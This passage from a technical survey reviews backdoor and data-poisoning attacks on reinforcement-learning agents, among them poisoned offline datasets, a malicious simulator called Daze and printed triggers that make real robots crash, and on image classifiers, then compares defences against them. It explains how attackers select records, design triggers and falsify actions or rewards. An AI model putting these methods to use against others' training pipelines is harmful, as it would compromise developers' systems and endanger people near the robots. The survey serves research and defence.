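The attacker needs much more knowledge than in Witches' Brew, where one trained surrogate is enough to compute all the poisons in advance. The Atari agents learned with PPO, which discards old experience as the policy changes, so the attacker has to read the victim's current parameters and compute new poisons throughout training. When Foley and colleagues computed the poisons on a separate Breakout agent, the victim never took the target action, even though the attack altered every observation by up to 8 levels. They suspect that the two agents had different starting weights and were at different stages of training,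 and suggest using several surrogates at once. Using several surrogates helped against unknown image classifiers, but those surrogates could train on much the same images as the victim, whereas two game-playing agents soon see different screens.

### Poisoning a recorded dataset

In offline training, an attacker can publish a poisoned dataset and never needs access to the victim's computer. The attacker in *BAFFLE* alters 10 per cent of the records. In each one, the attacker adds a trigger to the observation, such as a white square covering 1 per cent of a road image, then replaces the recorded action with a harmful one and the recorded reward with a high one.

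The main difficulty is finding harmful actions. Reasonably competent policies usually collect these datasets, so even the actions with the lowest rewards may not be very bad. The attacker therefore trains a separate agent on the same data to earn as little reward as possible, and copies its choices. Adding the trigger to good actions and lowering their rewards also wouldn't be enough, because the victim would learn to avoid those actions when the trigger appeared but might choose harmless ones instead.

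The experiments covered nine offline algorithms on three robot-control tasks and one driving task. Without the trigger, poisoned agents' returns were on average 3.4 per cent lower than those of clean agents. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, about 5 per cent of an episode, their average return fell by 47 to 65 per cent, depending on the task. Spreading the same number of triggered steps over the episode did less damage.

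Many offline algorithms are cautious about unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely occur in the data, because it can't test them. This caution can also block a poisoned action. In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to get around it using only 5 per cent of the records.

Their attacker also changes the observation, the action and the reward:

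- **Observation.** The attacker picks one feature that is strongly correlated with others, such as a joint angle, and sets it to its 95th percentile. The value is normal by itself, but the combination with the other features is unusual and serves as the trigger.
- **Action.** The attacker starts from the recorded action and moves it a few small steps in the direction that most reduces its estimated value. The result is worse but still resembles actions in the data.
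- **Reward.** The attacker replaces it with a high one. (The text specifies the maximum reward, but the pseudocode uses the 75th percentile.)

To choose which records to alter, the attacker trains a network on the clean data to estimate action values, then computes each record's *temporal-difference error*:

$$\big|\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big|$$

The attacker poisons the 5 per cent of records with the largest gaps between the estimated value of an action and the value implied by its reward and the next state. It targets these records because large gaps cause large updates.

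Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with BAFFLE on three simulated robots. These are the returns of a two-legged walker trained with CQL:

| When the trigger appears | BAFFLE, 10% of records | CS-GBA, 5% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,402 | 3,430 |
| Every 50 steps | 3,345 | 3,176 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,234 | 3,166 |
| Every 10 steps | 1,336 | 452 |
| 20 steps in a row | 2,175 | 1,791 |

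CS-GBA did more damage with half as many poisons, but neither attack had much effect when the trigger appeared only once every 20 steps. Choosing the records carefully made a large difference. With randomly chosen records, the walker still earned 2,972 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps.

The tables don't show how an unpoisoned walker performs with the same false joint reading, so some of the damage may come from the false reading itself rather than from the poisoning.

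The unequal poisoning rates also complicate the comparison. On a one-legged hopper trained with CQL, BAFFLE reduced the return without the trigger to 951, about half the normal level, while CS-GBA left it at 1,941. But when Zhao and colleagues raised CS-GBA's poisoning rate to 10 per cent, this return fell to 937. BAFFLE's type of trigger also reduced the return to 978 at a rate of 5 per cent, so both the rate and the trigger seem to matter.

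### A simulator that never touches the rewards

Attackers who poison recorded data this way have to falsify rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing rewards or even seeing them. Their attacker writes a robot simulator and releases it. Common simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the victim's own code computes the reward. The attacker doesn't know what task the victim will train on, but can rely on random actions working badly in almost any task.

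The attack, called Daze, punishes an agent that ignores the trigger by making it act at random for a while. Its decision process has three types of state. *Clean states* belong to the original task, *triggered states* show the trigger, and *dazed states* carry some other mark, such as added noise, so that the network can distinguish them from clean states.

| Current state | Agent's choice | Action the simulator carries out | Next state |
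|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Any action | The agent's choice | Triggered with probability $\beta$, otherwise clean |
| Triggered | The target action | Whatever the agent would have done without the trigger | Clean |
| Triggered | Any other action | A random action | Dazed |
| Dazed | Any action | A random action | Dazed with probability $p_\phi$, otherwise clean |

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step forward and nothing for its three other actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always moving forward has a discounted return of 10. Now suppose the trigger appears and the target action is "turn left". If the agent chooses "turn left", the simulator moves it forward as usual, so the choice is worth 10. If the agent chooses "forward", the simulator takes a random action and the agent enters a dazed state. With $p_\phi = 0.5$, a dazed state is worth 8.64, so choosing "forward" at the trigger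 is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 8.64 = 8.02. The agent should therefore choose "turn left".

If each step forward earned 20 instead of 1, the two choices would be worth 200 and 160. The punishment grows with the task's rewards, even though the attacker never sees them. TrojDRL's fixed rewards can't adjust like this, and SleeperNets can only do so by reading the victim's rewards.

Daze needs random actions to be harmful. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ reasonable if, in every state, following it is better than taking one random action and then following it:

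$$V^\pi(s) > \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions. They assume that for every unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one with a higher value in every state. They explain this as a requirement that random actions are never part of an optimal policy. (The formal version is much stricter. A policy might act randomly in the first state of a task and perfectly afterwards. If the agent can never return to the first state, no policy can have a higher value in the later ones. The proof only needs the informal version.)

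Their first theorem states that any optimal policy in the altered process always takes the target action in triggered states. Obeying the trigger gives the agent the full value of the clean state. Disobeying gives it a random action and then, at best, the full value of whatever state comes next. By the assumption, that is worth less. (With continuous actions, where the attacker accepts anything within a threshold of the target action, the theorem can only guarantee an action within that threshold.)

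The second theorem states that a policy that is optimal in the altered process is also optimal in the original task. This follows almost directly, because an agent that always obeys the trigger never enters a dazed state and so faces only the original task.

Random actions may be harmless in some states, for example where two routes to a destination are equally long. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work there, because the dazed agent later reaches states where random actions do matter.

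### Daze in practice

A real simulator has no access to what the agent would have done without the trigger. So when the agent obeys, the simulator returns the clean version of the same state without moving anything, and the agent chooses again. This delays the agent by one step, so in the example above, obeying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 10.

In the practical version, the simulator also sets the number of random steps in the punishment by multiplying the distance between the chosen action and the target action by a constant $k$, usually 8. With discrete actions, any wrong action has a distance of 1 and leads to eight random steps. In the example, disobeying is then worth 5.7. With continuous actions, the punishment is shorter for actions closer to the target, so the agent can find the target action gradually.

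Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three MuJoCo tasks and two robot simulations of their own, with the trigger in 1 per cent of steps. An attack succeeded at a given step if every component of the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target. They also adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions by making the false rewards depend on the distance from the target action. The table gives success rates with benign returns in brackets, averaged over five trainings:

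| Task | Daze | Adapted TrojDRL | Adapted SleeperNets | Unpoisoned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% (1,628) | 20.3% (604) | 3.3% (1,511) | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% (2,322) | 25.6% (985) | 7.5% (1,932) | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% (−5.1) | 65.5% (−15.8) | 0.0% (−5.3) | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% (227) | 65.5% (224) | 99.8% (159) | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% (393) | 5.4% (375) | 74.5% (404) | 441 |

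Daze was the only attack that worked reliably on all five tasks while largely preserving ordinary performance. Its returns on Half Cheetah and Waiter were 6 and 11 per cent below normal, but with five training runs these differences could be due to chance.

The rivals' results say less about how well false rewards can work. Their original designers hadn't built them for continuous actions, and TooBadRL had already done much better on similar tasks. (As printed, the formula for the adapted rewards would even favour actions far from the target, presumably because of a missing minus sign.)

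The 1 per cent rate also excludes the dazed steps, which made up a further 0.2 to 2.3 per cent of training. The punishment also has to be long enough. In a separate set of training runs on Hopper, success was 40 per cent with $k = 1$ and 92 per cent with $k = 8$.

In the MuJoCo tasks, an extra number at the end of the observation indicated when the trigger was present, so these tests show that an agent can learn the backdoor from random actions alone, but not that it can recognise a realistic trigger. In the Atari tests, the trigger was a small checkerboard on the screen. With 0.3 per cent of steps triggered, Daze succeeded 98 to nearly 100 per cent of the time on four games. One was Frogger, where SleeperNets had failed completely in the earlier tests that kept rewards within their normal range, a limit that doesn't affect Daze.

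Most of these agents learned with PPO. Daze did even better on the MuJoCo tasks against another algorithm, TD3, succeeding 99.5 to 100 per cent of the time. It was less reliable against DQN, an older algorithm. With 0.3 per cent of steps triggered, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time on Breakout, with a standard deviation of 17 points across training runs.

### The closest equivalent to a clean label

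| Attack | Observation | Recorded action | Recorded reward | What the attacker has to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute Order 66 | Barely changed | True | True | The victim's parameters throughout training |
| BAFFLE | Trigger added | False | False | The dataset |
| CS-GBA | One feature changed | False | False | The dataset |
| Daze | Trigger or dazed mark added | The agent's choice, but not always carried out | True | The agent's actions |

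Execute Order 66 comes closest to a clean-label attack. An expert who checked the training records would find real actions, real rewards and screens that look normal. But the attacker needs constant access to the victim's parameters, and anyone with that access could probably tamper with the agent more easily.

The Daze attacker needs to know almost nothing about the victim. The rewards are correct for what happened in the simulator, but the link between the action and its result is false. An expert might see a car accelerate just after the agent chose to brake. Such a record could still pass as normal, because developers often add random disturbances to simulated actions and observations to help their robots cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide both the trigger and the random actions among these disturbances.

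None of these studies combines unaltered actions and rewards with an attacker who can't see the victim's network. Offline training seems the natural place to try this, since the data don't change as the agent learns and the attacker could prepare the poisons on surrogate networks. But an attacker who can't alter actions or rewards has to work with the examples already in the dataset. An image dataset contains thousands of frogs that can be turned into poisons, while a competent driver's log contains few cases where driving off the road earned a high reward.

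### Trials on robots

Rathbun and colleagues also built their Intersection and Waiter tasks in a laboratory. In Intersection, a TurtleBot2, a small wheeled robot, must let another robot cross before driving on. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. Both robots use a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours. The trigger is a small foam plus sign hung from the ceiling. During training, the simulator slightly varied the trigger's size and position.

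The success rates of 92.3 and 93.2 per cent for these tasks come from simulation, although the original table lists them under "Real World Environments". The evidence from physical robots consists of a few recorded runs, with no success rate. In one, the TurtleBot2 begins to stop, then sees the plus sign, drives on and crashes into the other robot. In another, the Fetch robot turns sharply left, hits a wall and drops the ball. Plots of the robots' speeds, from two runs per task, show the same change in behaviour.

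These runs show that a trigger learned from simulated images can work through a real, noisier camera. The researchers made this easier by matching the laboratory's size to the simulation and surrounding it with plain walls. They don't describe any hardware runs that showed the foam sign to an unpoisoned robot, so these runs alone can't rule out that an unfamiliar object in front of the camera would disturb any agent.

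In *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on a physical robot. Their TurtleBot3 drives to a goal around obstacles, and the trigger is a printed patch on the floor. The robot has a camera and a laser scanner that measures distances in all directions. The patch changes only the camera image, so the attacker can't control the scanner's readings when the trigger appears.

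The policy's commands also pass through standard control software before the robot carries them out. This software limits the speed, smooths sudden changes and is designed to prevent collisions, so a backdoor that makes the policy output a sharp turn may have little effect on the robot.

The attack, DGBA, uses an image generator to produce many versions of the patch during training. The attacker also scales, rotates, recolours and partly covers them. The policy should then recognise the patch from different angles and in different light. The attacker poisons the 5 per cent of steps with the largest positive or negative advantages, since these affect training most. For the trial, Huang and colleagues printed one patch and placed it in front of an obstacle. An attack succeeded if the robot then took the action the attacker had chosen (turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop).

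| Attack on a PPO agent | Reaches the goal without the patch | Follows the target behaviour with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% |

DGBA's success rate depends heavily on how the patch looks to the camera. It fell to 43.4 per cent with one fixed patch instead of generated ones, and to 56.7 per cent without the scaling, recolouring and other changes.

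Huang and colleagues also blame the control software for the poor results of the older attacks, but they report no tests of the same policies with that software switched off. The older attacks may have failed mainly because the robot didn't recognise the trigger.

DGBA's attacker may also be stronger than Huang and colleagues describe. They say the attacker can alter only a small part of the training data, but their method also adds a loss to the training updates that pushes the policy towards the target behaviour. Someone who only supplied poisoned data couldn't add this loss. The result is good evidence that a printed trigger can control a robot, but weaker evidence that an outsider could plant the backdoor.

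The paper doesn't state the number of trials. If 83.5 per cent is a simple share of runs, there were at least 79, the smallest number that gives that figure. With 79 runs, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to make DGBA's lead over BadRL convincing for the policies tested.

Rathbun and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent to cause harmful behaviour on a real robot. DGBA appeared a month before their February 2026 paper, so the broad claim belongs to DGBA by date. Neither paper cites the other. Huang and colleagues don't explicitly claim to be first, but they describe earlier attacks as tested only in simulation. Daze still appears to be the first such attack to reach a robot without any access to rewards.

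Both teams trained their agents in simulation before putting them on robots. The trials therefore test whether a camera picks up the trigger and whether the motors carry out the resulting command, which simulations can only approximate. They don't test whether an attacker could get a poisoned simulator or dataset into a company's training process. They also don't show how often training would produce a backdoor that works on hardware, because neither team says how many separately trained policies it put on its robots.

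## Comparative tests of attacks and defences for image classifiers

Published success rates for attacks on image classifiers come from experiments with different networks, training methods and amounts of data. To find out how much these differences matter, Schwarzschild and colleagues reran four attacks under roughly their original conditions, changed one condition at a time, and then compared six attacks under common rules. Most of the attacks did much worse against victim models trained in an ordinary way. Researchers have proposed many defences, but several of the best known work by detecting a trigger and are of little use against a poison aimed at one unaltered photograph.

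### Four attacks under their original conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran four attacks 100 times each on CIFAR-10. Feature collision and Convex Polytope target one image. The other two attacks, from Turner and colleagues and from Saha and colleagues, plant backdoors with correctly labelled images. Turner and colleagues' trigger is visible in the training images, while Saha and colleagues' is hidden. Each run tested one target image, which carried the trigger if the attack used one.

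| | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Visible trigger | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's network | Small AlexNet | ResNet-18 | Narrow ResNet | Modified AlexNet |
| Layers trained | All, from trained weights | Last | All, from random weights | Last |
| Training images | 50,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Poisons | 50 | 5 | 500 | 800 |
| Largest pixel change | No fixed limit | 25.5 levels | 16 levels | 16 levels |
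| Success rate | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |

These rates aren't enough to rank the attacks. Convex Polytope needed only five poisons, but its training set was a hundredth the size of the others', and its pixel changes were large enough to make an image of an airplane visibly noisy. Schwarzschild and colleagues call one of feature collision's altered cat images unrecognisable, so the attack's poisons weren't always clean-label. Feature collision also did better in these tests than in those by Shafahi and colleagues, possibly because the victim model trained for 20 epochs instead of 10.

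### Changing one condition at a time

| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Visible trigger | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Ordinary training methods | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Features learned from a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
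| Architecture the attacker hadn't used | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

(Convex Polytope already used a ResNet-18 victim, and the visible trigger already faced an unfamiliar architecture, so those two figures are the original ones.)

"Ordinary training methods" here means rescaling pixel values to a standard range, cropping and flipping images at random, and training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, another training algorithm. Switching from Adam to SGD weakened only one of the two attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested with both, although they conclude that SGD makes networks much harder to poison. With rescaling, crops and flips in place, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 37 per cent under Adam to 12 per cent under SGD, while feature collision's rose from 42 to 51 per cent. Rescaling, cropping and flipping must therefore account for most of the drop in feature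 collision's success rate under ordinary training.

The visible trigger's success rate fell from 86 to 1 per cent because Schwarzschild and colleagues put the patch in one corner, where crops and flips make it useless, as Turner and colleagues had found.

In the original tests, the victim fine-tuned a network on images it had already seen, which is unusual in practice. For the row on features learned from a different dataset, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Feature collision and the hidden trigger both did slightly better in this test than the 4 and 18 per cent to which they had already dropped on ResNet-18, and Convex Polytope succeeded every time. The change of architecture therefore probably weakened the first two attacks more than the change of dataset did, although Schwarzschild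 and colleagues suggest that using a different dataset makes most of the attacks weaker.

Dataset size affected attack success even with the poisoning rate fixed at 1 per cent. As the training set grew from 500 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 images with 500 poisons, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while the visible-trigger attack's rose from 6 to 92 per cent. Which attack looks stronger therefore depends on the size of the dataset used in the test. Convex Polytope probably did worse on the larger dataset because more genuine images lay near the target, which was also the main reason Bullseye Polytope's attacks failed.

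Attacks also succeed less often when the attacker doesn't have the exact target photograph. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right before testing it, feature collision succeeded 7 per cent of the time and Convex Polytope 40 per cent. The choice of classes mattered less. Feature collision succeeded 80 per cent of the time on its original paper's pair, airplanes and frogs, and 92 per cent on random pairs, while Convex Polytope's difference of 5 points could be chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues nevertheless say that success rates change dramatically between the original papers' fixed pairs and random ones.

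Backdoor attacks succeed more often with a larger trigger. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time with a 3-by-3-pixel patch and 69 per cent of the time with an 8-by-8-pixel patch.

### Six attacks under common rules

For the common benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues let the attacker change pixels by at most 8 levels and drew the targets at random, using the same draws for every attack. All victims used ordinary training methods. In the fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, the features came from CIFAR-100 and the victim trained the last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker had one ResNet-18, and the victim used either that network or one of two others with different architectures. When the victim trained from scratch, 500 of the 50,000 images were poisons. The researchers ran similar tests on TinyImageNet with 250 poisons, and added Bullseye Polytope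 and Witches' Brew to the comparison:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
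| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Visible trigger | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

(The score page that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues put online gives feature collision 32 per cent on unknown TinyImageNet networks. The paper's error estimate for this entry is the one it uses for fewer than five successes, so 2 per cent is probably right.)

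Some of the lowest scores may reflect ordinary classification errors rather than poisoning. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 classified about 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 2 per cent of random images to any given wrong class without an attack. The visible trigger's score of 5 per cent over 100 trials is barely distinguishable from that rate.

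The averages for training from scratch combine very different results across architectures. Witches' Brew succeeded 45 per cent of the time on ResNet-18, 25 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues reported 90 per cent on ResNet-18, twice the rate found here, with an attacker who could change pixels by twice as much. Bullseye Polytope's lead over Witches' Brew on TinyImageNet could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 25 trials.

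The rules also limit the attacker to a single surrogate. In a further test with 100 poisons instead of 25, feature collision succeeded on 5 per cent of unknown networks when the attacker used one architecture, and on 33 per cent when the attacker used several. The low scores against unknown networks are therefore partly a result of the single-surrogate limit.

Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 25 poisons because that is already a tenth of the base class's 250 images. To estimate how many images an outsider could supply, they searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. In the TinyImageNet tests, the attacker controls a larger share, with 250 poisons from a class of 500 images.

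### Looking for traces in the features

The first defences tried to find and delete poisoned images. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) first train a network on the suspect data. For each class, they collect the images' feature vectors, subtract the average, and find the direction in which the vectors vary most. Each image's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. They then remove the images with the highest scores and retrain from random weights.

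The method assumes that the trigger moves the poisons' features far from the rest of the class. This is plausible for a BadNets-style attack, since the trigger is the network's main reason for classifying a mislabelled airplane as a bird. Tran and colleagues proved that removing the highest scores separates the two groups almost completely if

$$\|\mu_p - \mu_c\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

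where $\mu_p$ and $\mu_c$ are the average features of the poisons and the clean images, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If the poisons make up 5 per cent of the class, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. At 1 per cent, they have to be about 24 apart. A small number of poisons is therefore harder to find, unless they stand out more.

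Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with small triggers, some of them a single pixel, to one CIFAR-10 class. Before cleaning, the ResNet classified 74 to nearly 100 per cent of triggered test images as the attacker wanted. After cleaning, this rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisons survived the cleaning, but those weren't enough to plant the backdoor again. (Turner and colleagues had needed about 75.)

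The developer has to guess how many poisons there might be and remove 1.5 times that many images from every class, including classes that contain no poisons. A guess of 500 means discarding about 7,500 images in total. Ordinary accuracy still stayed between 92 and 93 per cent.

The method did badly when the labels were correct and the trigger was hidden. Saha and colleagues tested it on their own poisons, told it which class was poisoned, and set it to flag 135 images, though there were only 100 poisons. It found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, and almost half at best. They attribute this to the poisons' features, which were hardly separate from those of the clean images.

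Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train on the suspect data and examine the last hidden layer. They reduce each class's feature vectors to fewer dimensions, then sort the vectors into two groups with the k-means algorithm. They assume that clean and poisoned images get the same label because of different features. For example, a stop sign mislabelled as a speed-limit sign still has the features of a stop sign, plus the trigger.

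Because k-means always produces two groups, the developer must decide whether one of them is poisoned. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, so a group with only 10 per cent of the images is suspicious. The developer can also run a slower check, which is to retrain the network without the group and see how it classifies the removed images. If it puts most of them in another class, they were probably mislabelled. In tests on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, k-means put the poisoned examples in a separate group more than 99 per cent of the time.

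All three datasets contained mislabelled poisons with a uniform trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that feature clustering can fail when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. However, Tran and colleagues removed such backdoors, so some trace remains in the features, although clustering may not find it.

Neither method suits poisons aimed at one image, because there may be only five poisons, with no pattern in common. Both methods also compute features after training on the poisons, and in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments that training moved the features of the poisoned frog images back towards those of the clean frog images.

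### Reconstructing the trigger

A company that buys a trained network may have no training data to inspect. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to look for a backdoor in the network itself. For each class, the company searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to images from every other class, makes the network assign them to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the network probably has a backdoor and the pattern approximates its trigger. The company can then retrain the network on images that carry the pattern under their correct labels.

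Suppose a road-sign network has 40 classes. For 39 of them, the search has to repaint about a third of the sign to change the network's prediction. For "speed limit", a yellow square covering 2 per cent of the sign is enough. This difference reveals the backdoor even to a developer who has never seen the trigger.

The search assumes that one small, fixed pattern works on many images, so it can miss triggers that vary from image to image. An attack without a trigger leaves nothing to reconstruct. In 2021 Zhu, Ning and colleagues reported that existing backdoor detectors failed on attacks aimed at one or a few specific images because the detectors depend on reconstructing the trigger or on the trigger's strong features.

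### Outvoting a poison

Poisons that collide with a target have a different weakness in that their labels don't match those of their neighbours in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, find each training image's $k$ nearest neighbours and delete the image if its label isn't the most common among them.

In an example with a one-dimensional feature space, the target is an airplane at 10 that isn't in the training set. Five training airplanes lie at 10.6, 10.7, 10.8, 10.9 and 11, and the attacker has placed two poison frogs at 9.9 and 10.1. With $k = 3$, the nearest neighbours of the frog at 10.1 are the other frog and the airplanes at 10.6 and 10.7. The vote is two to one for airplane, so the developer deletes the frog. The developer deletes the frog at 9.9 for the same reason and keeps all the airplanes.

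If the attacker adds a third frog at 10, each frog has the other two among its three nearest neighbours, so the developer keeps all three frogs. With $k = 5$, each frog has two frogs and three airplanes as neighbours, so the developer deletes all three frogs. Peri and colleagues advise making $k$ more than twice the number of poisons. Since the developer doesn't know that number, Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of images per class. With a much larger $k$, the defence deletes too many clean images.

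They tested the filter on sets of poisons that had succeeded against an undefended network:

| Attack | $k$ | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Convex Polytope | 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |

A simpler filter that deletes the images farthest from the centre of their class removed 509 of the 510 Convex Polytope poisons, but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons. Adversarial training stopped 98.6 per cent of the Convex Polytope attacks without deleting any images, but lowered accuracy from about 94 to 85 per cent.

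These are the best results for any filter against clean-label poisons without a trigger, but they depend on two favourable conditions. First, the developer already had a network trained on clean images and used its features to check the new ones. Someone who trains from scratch on poisoned data has no such network. Second, the tests used the two attacks that place poisons around the target. MetaPoison's poisons don't lie among the target's class, so their neighbours may well share their label. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be less effective against such poisons.

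The target's class must also be large enough to win the vote. The filter stopped fewer attacks when that class had less than about 70 per cent as many images as the other classes. Peri and colleagues solved this by copying the smaller class's images until the sizes matched.

### Blending the training images

Another approach leaves the poisons in the data but makes them less effective. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested two common training techniques, mixup and CutMix. Mixup takes a weighted average of two training images and their labels. For example, a blend of 70 per cent frog image and 30 per cent truck image is labelled 0.7 frog and 0.3 truck. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights their labels by area.

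The assumption is that blending makes the attacker's small, precise changes less effective. For instance, a pasted rectangle may cover a trigger or carry it into an image labelled mostly as another class. Borgnia and colleagues report that CutMix greatly weakened a backdoor attack while raising accuracy by 9 per cent, and that the defence also worked against attackers who had prepared for it.

Blending is attractive because a developer can use it without knowing whether any poisons exist or what kind they are, but it comes with no guarantee. Random crops and flips had also seemed to stop gradient matching, until Geiping and colleagues applied them while computing the poisons.

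### Certificates from separate training sets

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee against any attack that uses a small number of poisons. They use the same kind of vote as Blum and colleagues, with one network trained on each of $k$ groups, but a fixed rule assigns each image to a group using only the image itself. Adding or deleting a training image can therefore change only one vote. In their experiments, the group number is the sum of the image's pixel values modulo $k$.

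Suppose 100 networks vote on a photograph, 70 for "airplane" and 30 for "frog". The attacker does the most damage by switching a network's vote from "airplane" to "frog", which reduces the lead of 40 by 2. After 19 switches, "airplane" still wins 51 to 49, but a 20th creates a tie. If ties don't count as safe, the certificate covers 19 altered training examples, provided that each affects only one network.

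An altered image can affect two networks, however. If the change alters the sum of the pixel values, the image may leave one group and join another. Levine and Feizi therefore count an alteration as one deletion and one addition, and the certificate then covers only 9 altered images. This matters for clean-label attacks on existing photographs, while an attacker who uploads new images is limited to one network per image. The general formula is

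$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The last term is 1 if the other class comes first in the numbering, because the method settles ties in favour of the lower number.

More groups allow larger certificates, but each network then has less data:

| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy of the vote | Additions or deletions tolerated for at least half of test images |
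|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

On CIFAR-10, the developer gives up a lot of accuracy for protection against nine added or deleted training images. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, a normally trained ResNet-18 reached 95 per cent accuracy, and the attacks used up to 800 poisons. But the certificate guarantees only a minimum, so the vote may withstand many more poisons, especially if they were designed for a single network trained on all the data.

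The guarantee also covers backdoors, because a photograph with the trigger is another test image and the attacker still has to change enough votes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that this holds only if the trigger doesn't already fool the networks without any poisoning.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges these certified guarantees by using each group of images to help train several networks instead of one. There may be little room to enlarge them further. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both this method and the earlier one are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if an unproven conjecture is true and they use the learner that needs the least data.

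### Choosing a defence

| Defence | Clean-label poison aimed at one image | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Unlikely to work, with few poisons and no shared trigger | Works on mislabelled poisons, mostly fails on hidden triggers |
| Activation clustering | Unlikely to work, for the same reason | Works on mislabelled poisons with a uniform trigger |
| Neural Cleanse | Has no trigger to find | Suits small, fixed triggers |
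| Deep k-NN | Stops poisons placed around the target | Not designed for mislabelled triggers |
| Mixup and CutMix | Weaken the attack | Weaken the attack |
| Partition voting | Guaranteed for a few poisons | Guaranteed for a few poisons |

A developer mainly worried about unaltered target images would therefore start with the last three. Good results against published attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, because attackers can adapt. Researchers have repeatedly designed stronger poisons that overcome filters that worked on earlier ones.

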